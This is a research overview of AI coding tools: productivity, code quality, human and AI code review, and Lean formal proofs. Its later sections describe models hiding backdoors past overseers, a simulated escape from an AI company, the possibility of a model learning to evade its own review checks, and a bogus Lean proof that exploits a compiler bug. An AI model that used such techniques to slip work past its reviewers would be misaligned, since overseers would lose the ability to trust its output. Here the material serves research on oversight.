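Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, which would exaggerate the tool's measured effect. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23%, so busy periods might explain part of the AI effects but not an increase of 109%.

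Better models seem to have increased output even when the tool stayed the same. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits fell and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models. It rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. There was no such rise among early users of autocomplete, a tool whose model barely changed during the study. But at the company that tripled its pull requests, the release of Opus 4.5 had no measurable effect on how many were made.

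People may also have given the better models harder work. Demirer and colleagues cite a study of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in which developers sent the agent 44% more messages per week after the release of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The growth was concentrated in more complex tasks.

### Larger pull requests, by an unknown amount

With agents working alongside them, developers changed 8.4 times as many lines but opened only 1.65 times as many pull requests, which suggests that pull requests got larger. Dividing one figure by the other isn't a valid way to calculate how much larger (it would give five times), because each figure is an average of individual developers' percentage changes.

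Suppose a hobbyist goes from 100 lines a week to 1,600, while a professional stays at 10,000. The hobbyist opens one pull request a week and the professional ten throughout. Output per developer has grown by an average factor of 8.5 (16 for the hobbyist and 1 for the professional), but the total number of lines in their 11 weekly pull requests has grown by 15%, from 10,100 to 11,600.

The real data have the same feature, with commits rising by 217% among the least active quarter of developers who used these agents and by 62% among the most active. The two averages also cover different people, since Demirer and colleagues had to leave out anyone whose earlier output was zero. For Claude Code, the average for lines covers 17,180 developers, while the average for pull requests covers only 8,242.

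However, pull requests probably did grow. The average number of lines per commit did not fall after adoption, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Company records also show growth, although much less than fivefold.

### Why releases rose so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effects with a model in which each stage of production, from lines to files to commits and on up to releases, combines the previous stage's output with human work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of the other. If it is zero, a team needs the two in fixed proportions, just as a bicycle maker needs two wheels for every frame and gains nothing from extra frames. If it is high, plentiful code could replace scarce human work.

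The estimate is 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions. If code became 10% cheaper relative to human work, a team trying to keep costs down would use only about 2.5% more code for each hour of human work. The model also estimates that a 1% increase in one stage's output raises the next stage's output by 0.75%, at least for small changes. For larger changes, if output at one stage grows to A times its earlier level, output at the next grows to

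(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times its earlier level. Autocomplete raised lines to 3.28 times their earlier level, and the formula turns this into 1.54 times as many files, close to the measured 1.51. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59%, because the first term would shrink to zero and leave 0.25^(−1/3) = 1.59.

Agents working alongside developers raised the number of files by 187%, far above that limit. In the model, this is possible because agents also do some of the work at later stages. Demirer and colleagues describe the model as highly stylized. They fitted the elasticity to the autocomplete results alone and assumed it was the same at every stage, so it summarizes how autocomplete's effect faded rather than measuring how much review a line of code needs.

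The study also doesn't show that review holds releases back. Autocomplete increased lines of code by 228% but pull requests by only 11%. The study counts pull requests when developers open them, so most of the effect disappeared before any reviewer saw the code. Releases rose by 10%, almost as much as pull requests. Review could explain the smaller increase in pull requests only if developers held them back because they knew their reviewers were busy.

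For agents working alongside developers, the increase fell from 65% for pull requests to 20% for releases. Review happens between these stages, but so do testing and decisions about what to release. Each release may also contain more changes than before. Demirer and colleagues did not measure how long reviews took or how many defects reviewers caught, so their data can't separate these explanations.

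### Complexity after adopting AI tools

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to the code in projects that adopted Cursor at different times. It compares 806 repositories that added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 that never added one but had similar histories, including their activity over the previous six months.

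In the first month, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from SonarQube, the analyser that Sonar used to compare models, rose by 30% and the total cognitive complexity of the code rose by 42%, and both increases lasted. He et al. think that some developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it, which would explain why only the gain in speed faded.

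In a second model that accounted for the size of the codebase, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but raised complexity by about 9%. That model also held the previous month's complexity constant, so codebase size alone can't explain the drop from 42% to 9%. The results suggest that the extra warnings came mostly from having more code, while some of the added complexity came from how the code was written.

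In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) used the same method to study agents that submit their own pull requests. In 401 repositories with no visible use of AI editors, lines added per month rose by 77% and complexity by 35%. In another 117 that had already used AI editors, complexity rose by 43%, but lines added did not change significantly. However, two months before the first agent pull request, complexity in this second group was already significantly higher than expected, so the agents can't have caused all of the difference.

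Neither study can show whether better models write more complex code, because the repositories didn't record which model a developer used. How a team uses its tools may also affect code quality. In *A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), projects that kept written instructions for AI tools in the repository tended to lose less quality after adopting agents. Many of the Cursor projects may not have had a regular reviewer, since half of them had three contributors or fewer.

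### How long the problems last

If reviewers miss a problem, someone may still remove it later. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked problems in 302,579 AI-authored commits from 6,299 repositories. They ran automatic analysers on each file before and after the commit, and counted a warning as new only if it was on a line the commit had changed. They then checked whether each new warning was still present in the latest version of the project.

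About 9% of the commits introduced at least one warning. Together they introduced 484,366 warnings, 89% of which were code smells. Of the warnings that Liu and colleagues could track, 22.7% were still there in the latest version. The share was 21% for warnings less than three months old and 23% for those more than nine months old. If developers had been steadily clearing old problems, a smaller share of the older warnings should have survived. Most warnings may disappear early or not at all, although the older and newer ones also came from different mixes of tools and projects.

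The survival rate is uncertain. Liu and colleagues counted a warning as gone if someone had deleted or rewritten the file, even if nobody had noticed the problem. They checked 99 warnings by hand and judged 86% to be real problems. Their accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 had survived, about twice the rate in the whole dataset, so the survival rate may depend heavily on which commits researchers examine.

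Liu and colleagues also did not attempt a human baseline, because developers can use AI without leaving a trace and a supposedly human group would contain an unknown amount of AI code. The 22.7% is therefore not evidence that problems last longer in AI-written code than in human-written code. Earlier research they cite found that code smells written by people can also remain for a long time. The AI-authored commits removed slightly more code smells than they introduced (439,817 against 432,748), but introduced about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed.

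Many of the surviving problems may not have been hard to find. Undefined names made up 82% of the correctness warnings. In one of Intel's projects, for example, GitHub Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, which made a script fail. A maintainer fixed it three weeks later. An analyser can detect this kind of mistake immediately, so it probably lasted because nobody had run one rather than because the code was too subtle for a person to understand.

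CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, reports 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written pull requests as in human-written ones, but its comparison doesn't control for the task. At the company that tripled its pull requests, the median AI-authored one was 1.6 times as long as the others. A similar difference in length in CodeRabbit's sample could produce most of the gap even if both groups had the same number of issues per line.

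### How people review AI-written pull requests

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents received no review. Projects differ greatly in how often they review pull requests, so this figure alone doesn't show that reviewers neglect AI-written ones. In repositories with both AI-written and human-written pull requests, 29% of the AI-written ones received no review, compared with 35% of the human-written ones.

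AI tools wrote many of these reviews, so the figures below count only human participation in the repositories with both kinds of pull request. They are calculated from the totals that Duma and colleagues report.

| | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Share that a person helped to review | 30% | 31% |
| Share that only people reviewed | 6% | 17% |
| Human comments to steer an AI tool, per 100 pull requests | 17 | 1 |
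| Other human review comments, per 100 pull requests | 43 | 74 |

People were involved about equally often, but on the AI-written pull requests they spent more of their comments telling AI tools what to do, such as to fix a formatting error, and wrote about 40% fewer ordinary review comments. They may have examined AI code less closely, or found less to discuss. The ordinary comments also include brief remarks such as "thanks" and "done", and Duma and colleagues did not compare pull requests of similar size or difficulty. Some people may also have read the agent's code before the agent opened the pull request, and that reading would leave no public record.

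When people do comment on a passage of AI-written code, the discussion tends to be longer than for human-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about particular passages of code in 300 projects. Conversations that a person began averaged about 1.97 comments for AI-written code and 1.76 for human-written code, a difference of 11.8%. The figure for AI-written code comes from only 6,519 conversations, compared with 116,874 for human-written code.

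The extra comments don't necessarily mean that the code was harder to understand. In one case, a reviewer asked an agent to move some of its changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then said it couldn't create pull requests, and the conversation went on for 16 turns. Requests for clarification also made up a smaller share of reviewers' opening comments on AI-written code (17%) than on human-written code (31%). This agrees with the survey in which reviewers said they were less likely to ask an AI author to explain complicated logic.

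People's comments on AI code may have more effect than another result from Zhong and colleagues seems to show. After the first round of human comments, 17.5% of conversations about AI-written code had ended with a related change to the code, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. But 66.4% of the conversations about AI-written code continued past that round, while almost all of those about human-written code ended there. Among the AI-code conversations that did end there, 52% led to a change (17.5 ÷ 33.6), which is much closer to the figure for human-written code.

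### When the labels are wrong

All these comparisons depend on knowing which code an AI wrote. Some agents use their own GitHub accounts or add a signature to their work, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. Others submit work through a person's account. Developers can also copy code from a chatbot and leave no sign of it.

Different rules for identifying AI code can give very different samples. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) began with 4.6 million pull requests that a broad search had linked to AI agents, then set aside 38% because the evidence was too weak. For nearly all of those, the only evidence was the name of the branch (a separate line of work on the code), such as one beginning with `codex/`. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb don't accept a branch name alone because any user can choose it, but Demirer and colleagues used the same prefix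 to identify users of OpenAI's Codex.

Liu and colleagues checked 99 commits with AI signatures and confirmed all of them. This shows that the signatures are reliable, but it doesn't measure how much AI code lacks one. The human group is harder to verify. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from their human group after finding that automated tools had written them, and kept 5,574 for the comparison. Zhong and colleagues classified code by the account that submitted it, so AI code submitted by a person counted as human-written.

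This kind of mislabelling usually makes the two groups look more alike. Suppose 20% of AI-written changes and 10% of human-written ones contain a defect. If 30% of the changes labelled human-written are really AI-written, the human group will appear to have a defect rate of 13% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20%). The AI rate will then look about 1.5 times the human rate instead of twice it.

Labelled code could also be worse than AI-assisted code in general, if developers who carefully rewrite an agent's code submit it under their own names while those who accept it unread leave the agent's signature in place. Changes in labelling habits could be mistaken for changes in the models. If careful developers began to leave the signatures in, the defect rate of labelled code would fall even if neither the models nor the reviewers had improved.

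## Can AI reviewers close the gap?

AI models are getting better at reviewing code as well as writing it. If the two abilities improve together, the number of defects that get through might not rise even if people can no longer check AI-written work unaided. Some firms already depend on AI reviewers. At the company that tripled its output of pull requests, automated reviewers covered 84% of them by April 2026, and Meta's RADAR approves some changes that no person reads. The best AI reviewers now find most of the known bugs in public projects. They do worse when finding a bug requires knowledge from outside the change, and people who start from an AI's review tend not to search much further.

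### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI trained to quote passages from an answer and comment on what is wrong with them. In one example, ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`. The function checked whether a file's path began with those characters, so it would also accept files in `/safedir-old`. CriticGPT commented that a folder with a similar name could get past the check.

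To produce training examples, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI asked them to make sure that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily see which critiques had caught it. OpenAI used these rankings to train CriticGPT through RLHF.

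For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed code without help. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example, but CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs. The contractors wrote fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely beat the models, but these were the contractors who produced OpenAI's training data.

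Contractors also reviewed code with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), other contractors preferred these assisted reviews to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time. The assisted reviews were more comprehensive than those by people alone, but not more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The reviewers often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added new ones, so they mainly removed false alarms. The assisted reviews still contained more false alarms than those by people alone.

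The number of false alarms also depended on how long OpenAI allowed the critiques to be. For each piece of code, the final system generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

predicted human rating + bonus × number of passages quoted

A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which caught more bugs and raised more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two would produce the best training data.

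OpenAI then ran CriticGPT on training answers that a person had rated as flawless, most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person read the critique and in 24% of cases agreed that the answer deserved a much lower rating. Without critiques, a second person disagreed that strongly with a "flawless" rating only 6% of the time. Some of the difference must come from selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

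The code in these tests was short, and each bug was in one place. OpenAI acknowledged that if a task is extremely complex, even an expert with a model's help may be unable to judge the answer.

### Rapid progress on known bugs

Newer AI reviewers can search a whole repository and run its code. To measure their progress, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* introduced CRBugBench, the benchmark behind the miss rates of 20% and 36% given at the start. Its public part has 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of them before the code was merged, and the other half were reported and fixed afterward.

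The researchers used the SZZ algorithm to trace the escaped bugs to their origins, then had an AI model discard doubtful links. If a fix led back to several pull requests, they chose the one that last changed the largest share of the repaired lines. They checked 40 of the benchmark's bugs by hand and found that 37 were real and detectable from the available information.

Each AI reviewer received the project as it stood before the pull request, with all later history deleted so that it couldn't look up the fix. It was not told that the change contained a bug. It listed its findings in order of severity, and three AI judges voted on whether any of the top five described the known bug.

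| AI reviewer | Found, of bugs people caught | Found, of bugs people missed | Found by its top finding, all bugs | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 36.2% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 38.8% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 42.3% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.8% | 45.4% | 35.5% | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 36.4% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 36.6% | 3.1 |

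Between February and July 2026, average recall across both kinds of bug rose from 47.7% with Opus 4.6 to 71.9% with Opus 5. OpenAI's models improved much less, from 53.6% to 57.3%.

Opus 5 also reported almost three times as many findings as Opus 4.6, which gave it more chances to include the known bug. Recall rose by just six percentage points when only the top finding was counted, but from 47% to 63% when the top three were counted, so longer lists don't explain all of the progress. CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, so the additional findings could be other real bugs or false alarms that waste the author's time.

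Better reviewing may offset the changes in what models write for some kinds of defects but not others. On Sonar's tasks, Opus 5's code had 528 bug warnings and Opus 4.8's had 263. If each model reviewed its own code and missed bugs at its average CRBugBench rate (28.1% for Opus 5 and 41.7% for Opus 4.8), about 148 of these bugs would escape review with Opus 5, compared with 110 with Opus 4.8. But Opus 5 failed 62 of the tested tasks, while Opus 4.8 failed 93. At the same miss rates, about 17 failures would escape review with Opus 5, compared with 39 with Opus 4.8. These rates may not apply to Sonar's tasks, since CRBugBench uses changes from real projects going back to 2015.

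People and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of the CRBugBench bugs, which is the half that people caught plus 64.2% of the other half. The researchers chose equal numbers of caught and escaped bugs, so this figure doesn't estimate what a team would catch in practice. It also assumes that people search just as hard when they can see an AI's findings.

After adjusting for features such as the size of the change, the researchers found that people were better at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems.

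### Bugs that depend on context

The AI reviewers were less likely to find bugs in larger changes. An increase of one standard deviation in size (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied the odds of finding the bug by 0.59, which would reduce a 72% chance of detection to 60%. Bugs were also harder to find in changes that mixed several kinds of file, such as program code, tests and settings. If more capable models are writing larger changes, some of the progress in reviewing will only offset the extra length.

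Whether a bug was visible in the changed lines made a bigger difference. The odds of finding a visible bug were 2.6 times as high as for bugs that required knowledge of the project, other files or the program's behavior when it ran. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 tasks from two large private repositories, probably in part because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the change, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. However, four-fifths of the drop remained after adjusting for visibility. The models may also have learned about the public projects in training, but they could not have seen the private code.

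Across the six models in the table, the reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of reviews and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They mostly read and searched, and only about 8% of their steps ran code.

Some models also accepted the author's description of the code. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a code comment and the pull request's description both explained what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, but every model approved it. In another case, Opus 5 assumed a faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. If a coding agent writes faulty code and describes it confidently, the description could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way as a human one.

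AI reviewers did much worse on *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), another benchmark of known defects, where the best systems found only about a third of the defects. Two of its three setups neither ran code nor used tools, so they could not investigate a project as the CRBugBench reviewers did. The third was a commercial product whose inner workings are not public.

### Finding more bugs or raising fewer false alarms

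The OpenAI study by Trębacz and colleagues also found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the repository and run code than when it saw only the changed lines. Training the model specifically for code review improved the results further.

OpenAI could still trade recall for precision with any given model by changing its instructions, which ranged from reporting only critical problems the model was certain of to reporting as many problems as possible. OpenAI chose somewhat lower recall because developers tend to ignore or bypass a tool that often wastes their time. During training, OpenAI instead uses automated checks that catch as many errors as possible, since a false alarm there doesn't take up a developer's attention.

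An AI reviewer whose comments developers like can still miss most bugs. In *CR-Bench-v2*, 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects. A company that judged it only by its comments would not have known how many defects it missed.

Trębacz and colleagues also compared reviews of human-written code with reviews of code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They took problems that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then tested how many of them GPT-5.1-Codex could find with different computing budgets. It found a larger share in the human-written code at every budget. When the budget shrank, the share it found fell faster in the AI-written code.

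This is some of the most direct evidence that AI-written code is harder to check, although the checker was an AI. It doesn't show why. The same underlying model wrote and reviewed the Codex changes, so it may have repeated its own mistakes. The two groups of changes could also have involved different tasks or kinds of bug. The test leaves out any problem that the earlier reviewer missed, so true recall on both kinds of code could be lower.

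In everyday use at OpenAI, the difference looked smaller. Code authors made changes after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of those on human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues took this as a sign that the reviewer remained similarly effective, but these rates don't show how many problems it missed. They acknowledged that they had no clean way to measure whether a model was learning to evade its own checks, and warned that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

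### Mistakes that writer and reviewer share

A second AI provides less protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, which found that mistakes overlap more as models improve, built its measure of similarity on this formula:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. They are then both wrong on 5.5% of the questions, so the second model repeats 55% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. The full measure also accounts for how confident the models are and whether they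 choose the same wrong answer.

The researchers applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Choosing a reviewer from another company therefore may not remove the problem. AI judges also favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate (51% against 41% on a multiple-choice version of the test). The evidence comes from general knowledge and reasoning questions, not code, and the models are now old.

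In *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, Caridad (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review the same 1,000 pull requests, half written with Claude Code and half with Codex. GPT found more of the serious bugs in the Claude Code pull requests, and Claude found more of those in the Codex pull requests. Because both models reviewed the same pull requests, differences in difficulty can't explain this reversal. Caridad works at Greptile, which sells AI code review and has since introduced a feature that sends each pull request to a model that didn't write it.

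Combining reviews brought little benefit in CRBugBench. Average recall rose from 57.3% to 60.8% when GPT-5.6 Sol merged three of its own independent reviews, and to 59.8% when the three reviews came from different models, including Claude Opus 4.8. Both methods cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking a single model for a more comprehensive list of findings worked better and cost about the same.

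Some bugs may escape every model because none of them has learned the relevant rule. Zietsman (2026) planted five bugs that broke specialist rules and had four AI reviewers check each one five times. One program allowed a code for the external cause of an injury to be the main diagnosis, which American medical coding forbids, and the reviewers missed this in all 20 reviews. Another program had swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Claude wrote in all five of its reviews that the swapped figures were correct, while Gemini caught the mistake every time.

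Tests based on the rules caught all five bugs, but Zietsman had written them with those bugs in mind. The experiment was small, and two of the four reviewers used Claude models. Still, it illustrates that a reviewer has little chance of noticing a violation of a company rule that exists only in an internal document it hasn't seen. Better reasoning may not overcome that limit.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

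Automated tests remove many obvious mistakes before review, so an AI reviewer needs to catch the rest. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested whether AI reviewers can do this, using 90 AI-written changes to Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified benchmark's tests, but stricter tests and further checks by the researchers showed that 55 were wrong.

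Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at low, medium and high effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The models could read the repository and run their own tests.

| Reviewer | Wrong changes accepted, low effort | Wrong changes accepted, high effort | Correct changes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
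| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

Even the best setting missed almost half of the wrong changes. Shen and colleagues estimate that about 17% of Django changes that pass the ordinary tests are wrong. If Opus 5.5 reviewed these changes at high effort, about 9% of those it accepted would still be wrong.

The miss rates may be too high, because some of the stricter tests check behavior that nobody asked for. An AI model judged that the original request clearly required the tested behavior in only 6 of the 55 cases and did not require it in 32. Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 1 of the 6 and 17 of the 32. With so few clear-cut cases, the true miss rate could be far below 45%.

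Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. The reviewers may have decided that the defect was outside the request, or underestimated how much it mattered. If a company's system uses only the verdict, it will lose this information, but a person who reads the whole review could act on it.

The reviews were also quick. At high effort, Opus 5.5 typically took less than a minute and cost 12 cents on average, while the average Opus 5 review in CRBugBench took almost ten minutes and cost about $3. Longer reviews might have caught more wrong changes, although Opus 5.5 caught only one more at high effort than at medium.

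Familiarity with the project did not seem to help. When Shen and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the description of each problem, it reproduced 67% of the new lines in the official fixes, which suggests it had seen many of them in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong changes for problems whose fix it could reproduce in full, and 31% for other problems. It may have compared a change with a fix it remembered instead of working out whether the change was right, or the problems whose fixes it could reproduce may have been harder.

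The study doesn't measure errors shared by writer and reviewer, because the changes came from many different agents. Shen and Zhang are affiliated with Trust My Bot, a system that has an AI review code before accepting it.

### People who start from an AI review

Even a reviewer that misses half the bugs could be useful if it helped people find more. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The developers carried out 72 reviews of short programs in which the researchers had planted problems, ranging from duplicated code to logic errors. They started some reviews from scratch, some with a review written by GPT-4, and the rest with a review that described every planted problem. The developers believed an AI had produced this last kind of review, but the researchers had written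 it and used ChatGPT only to rephrase it.

Developers who started from GPT-4's review kept 89% of the problems it reported. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but their count of serious problems was no higher. They also concentrated on the places the review mentioned and looked in less varied places than developers without a review.

Neither kind of AI review saved time or made the developers more confident. Even with the complete review, they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. As long as people still verify an AI reviewer's findings, that work limits how much a better reviewer can reduce their workload.

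GPT-4 is now far behind the best AI reviewers, and it was given only a general request for a detailed review. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 found only 10% of the problems that people had raised in 240 pull requests. A current model would probably point developers to more serious bugs. But it wouldn't necessarily make them search the rest of the code, and OpenAI's contractors seldom added to CriticGPT's comments either. A team could ask people to write their own review before they see the AI's. That would preserve a second search but lose any time the AI saved.

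### Modelling the gap between overseer and writer

Whether AI reviewers can keep up depends on how much each improvement in general ability adds to checking and how much it adds to evading checks. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to get something past it. They use Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and give each model one rating for checking (C) and another for evading (E):

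chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E − C) ÷ 400))

As a model's general ability increases, each rating stays flat until the model is capable enough to play the game, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

Suppose a model has a rating of 1,200 for checking and 1,000 for evading. It would win 76% of games when overseeing an equally capable model. A more capable generation gains 200 points for checking and 400 for evading, which brings both ratings to 1,400. The overseer now wins only 50% of games, even though the two sides are still equally capable. If the gains were reversed, it would win 91%. Using the latest model as the reviewer therefore doesn't guarantee that oversight will keep up.

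Engels and colleagues measured these ratings in four games. In the one closest to code review, a model hid a deliberate fault (a backdoor) in a program that still had to pass its tests, and the overseer looked for anything suspicious. There, the evading rating rose faster with general ability than the checking rating. In the other three games (a simple form of debate, the party game Mafia and a simulated escape from an AI company), the checking rating rose faster.

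Their model also covers a chain of overseers, in which people trust a weak model to check a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose a model has a 400-point advantage when it oversees an equal, and each point of general ability adds one point to both ratings. It then has a 50% chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points more capable. With one intermediate model, each of the two steps has a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. With three, each of the four steps has an 85% chance, but all four succeed only 52% of the time.

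With the best number of steps and a 400-point gap in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the simulated escape. The debate figure is little better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

These percentages don't predict how real oversight will perform. The models tried to deceive because they were instructed to, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The estimates also assume that success at one step doesn't affect the next. In the backdoor game, stronger models did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those from weaker models.

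## Proofs too long to read but checked by computer

An AI reviewer can overlook an error because it makes the same mistake as the AI that wrote the work. Writing a proof in a formal language avoids this problem, because a program can then verify every step by fixed rules, however clever the author or persuasive the argument. In 2026, AI models produced formal proofs of between 13 and 43 million lines. Nobody could read all of that, but computers can check it. People still have to make sure that the theorem being proved is the intended one.

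### How a proof checker works

The proofs in this section use Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A theorem in Lean has a statement, which defines the claim, and a proof, which gives the steps. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of lecture notes from MIT, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the rules of logic. Authors can build on Mathlib, a library that people have reviewed. It has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

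The kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. Suppose a programmer at the bank in the earlier examples wants to prove that a withdrawal never leaves an account below zero:

```lean
theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Nat) : 0 ≤ balance - amount :=
  Nat.zero_le (balance - amount)
```

The first line states that the balance minus the amount is at least zero. The second proves it by citing a library theorem that every natural number is at least zero. The proof is correct and Lean accepts it, but it does not protect the bank. `Nat` is the type of whole numbers from zero up, and Lean returns zero when subtracting one `Nat` from another would give a negative result. The theorem therefore holds even when a customer withdraws $80 from an account containing $50. With `Int`, which includes negative numbers, the statement would have been false and Lean would have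 rejected any attempted proof.

Some mistakes in a statement become apparent when someone tries to prove it. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version that doesn't exclude zero. That version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so any attempt to prove it would fail. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous.

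People also have to check for extra assumptions. Lean lets an author assume a fact as an axiom or leave a gap marked `sorry`, and the command `#print axioms` lists what a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics needs only Lean's three standard axioms. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a tiny bogus proof that Lean marked as correct. It exploited a bug in a function that cuts a piece out of a string of text. One piece was empty according to the function's logical definition, but the compiled version returned the whole string. The proof combined the two results to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. `#print axioms` exposed the trick by listing a fourth axiom, which amounted to trusting the compiled code.

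A tool called Comparator automates much of this. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies one file with the intended statement, another with the proof, and a list of permitted axioms. The user then needs to read only the first file and the definitions it relies on.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. After two months of intensive checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap, which Wiles took a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* recounts this history and reports that in August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a formal proof in 11 days. The proof follows a simplified version of Wiles's 129-page argument. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally suggested priorities, but contributed no other mathematics or Lean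 code, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

The proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. At 400 lines an hour, the rate recommended after the Cisco study of code review, reading it once would take 32,500 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. A computer with 96 processor cores can build it in just under six hours, but not everyone has such a computer. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the theorem, ran out of memory when he examined the code for Anthropic. According to his blog, Xena Project, he declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a bigger machine.

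The agents made mistakes. They reviewed one another's statements before trying to prove them, and on the last day one agent approved a false lemma. Another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. An error like this might have reached publication in an ordinary paper, but Lean would not have accepted a proof of the lemma, though the agents could have wasted time trying to prove it.

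People didn't have to check what every intermediate theorem meant either. If a theorem was weaker than its name suggested, either it was still strong enough for the next step or the proof of that step failed. Several of the theorems are restricted versions of famous results, and Anthropic tells readers in its documentation not to cite them as the general ones.

During the run, the agents' platform compiled each proof separately, assuming the theorems it relied on. For the final checks, Anthropic's team recompiled everything as a single project, and this build would have failed if the final theorem had used a `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three. The build also derived Mathlib's own statement of the theorem from Anthropic's. Comparator confirmed the statement and the axioms, and nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, also accepted the proof.

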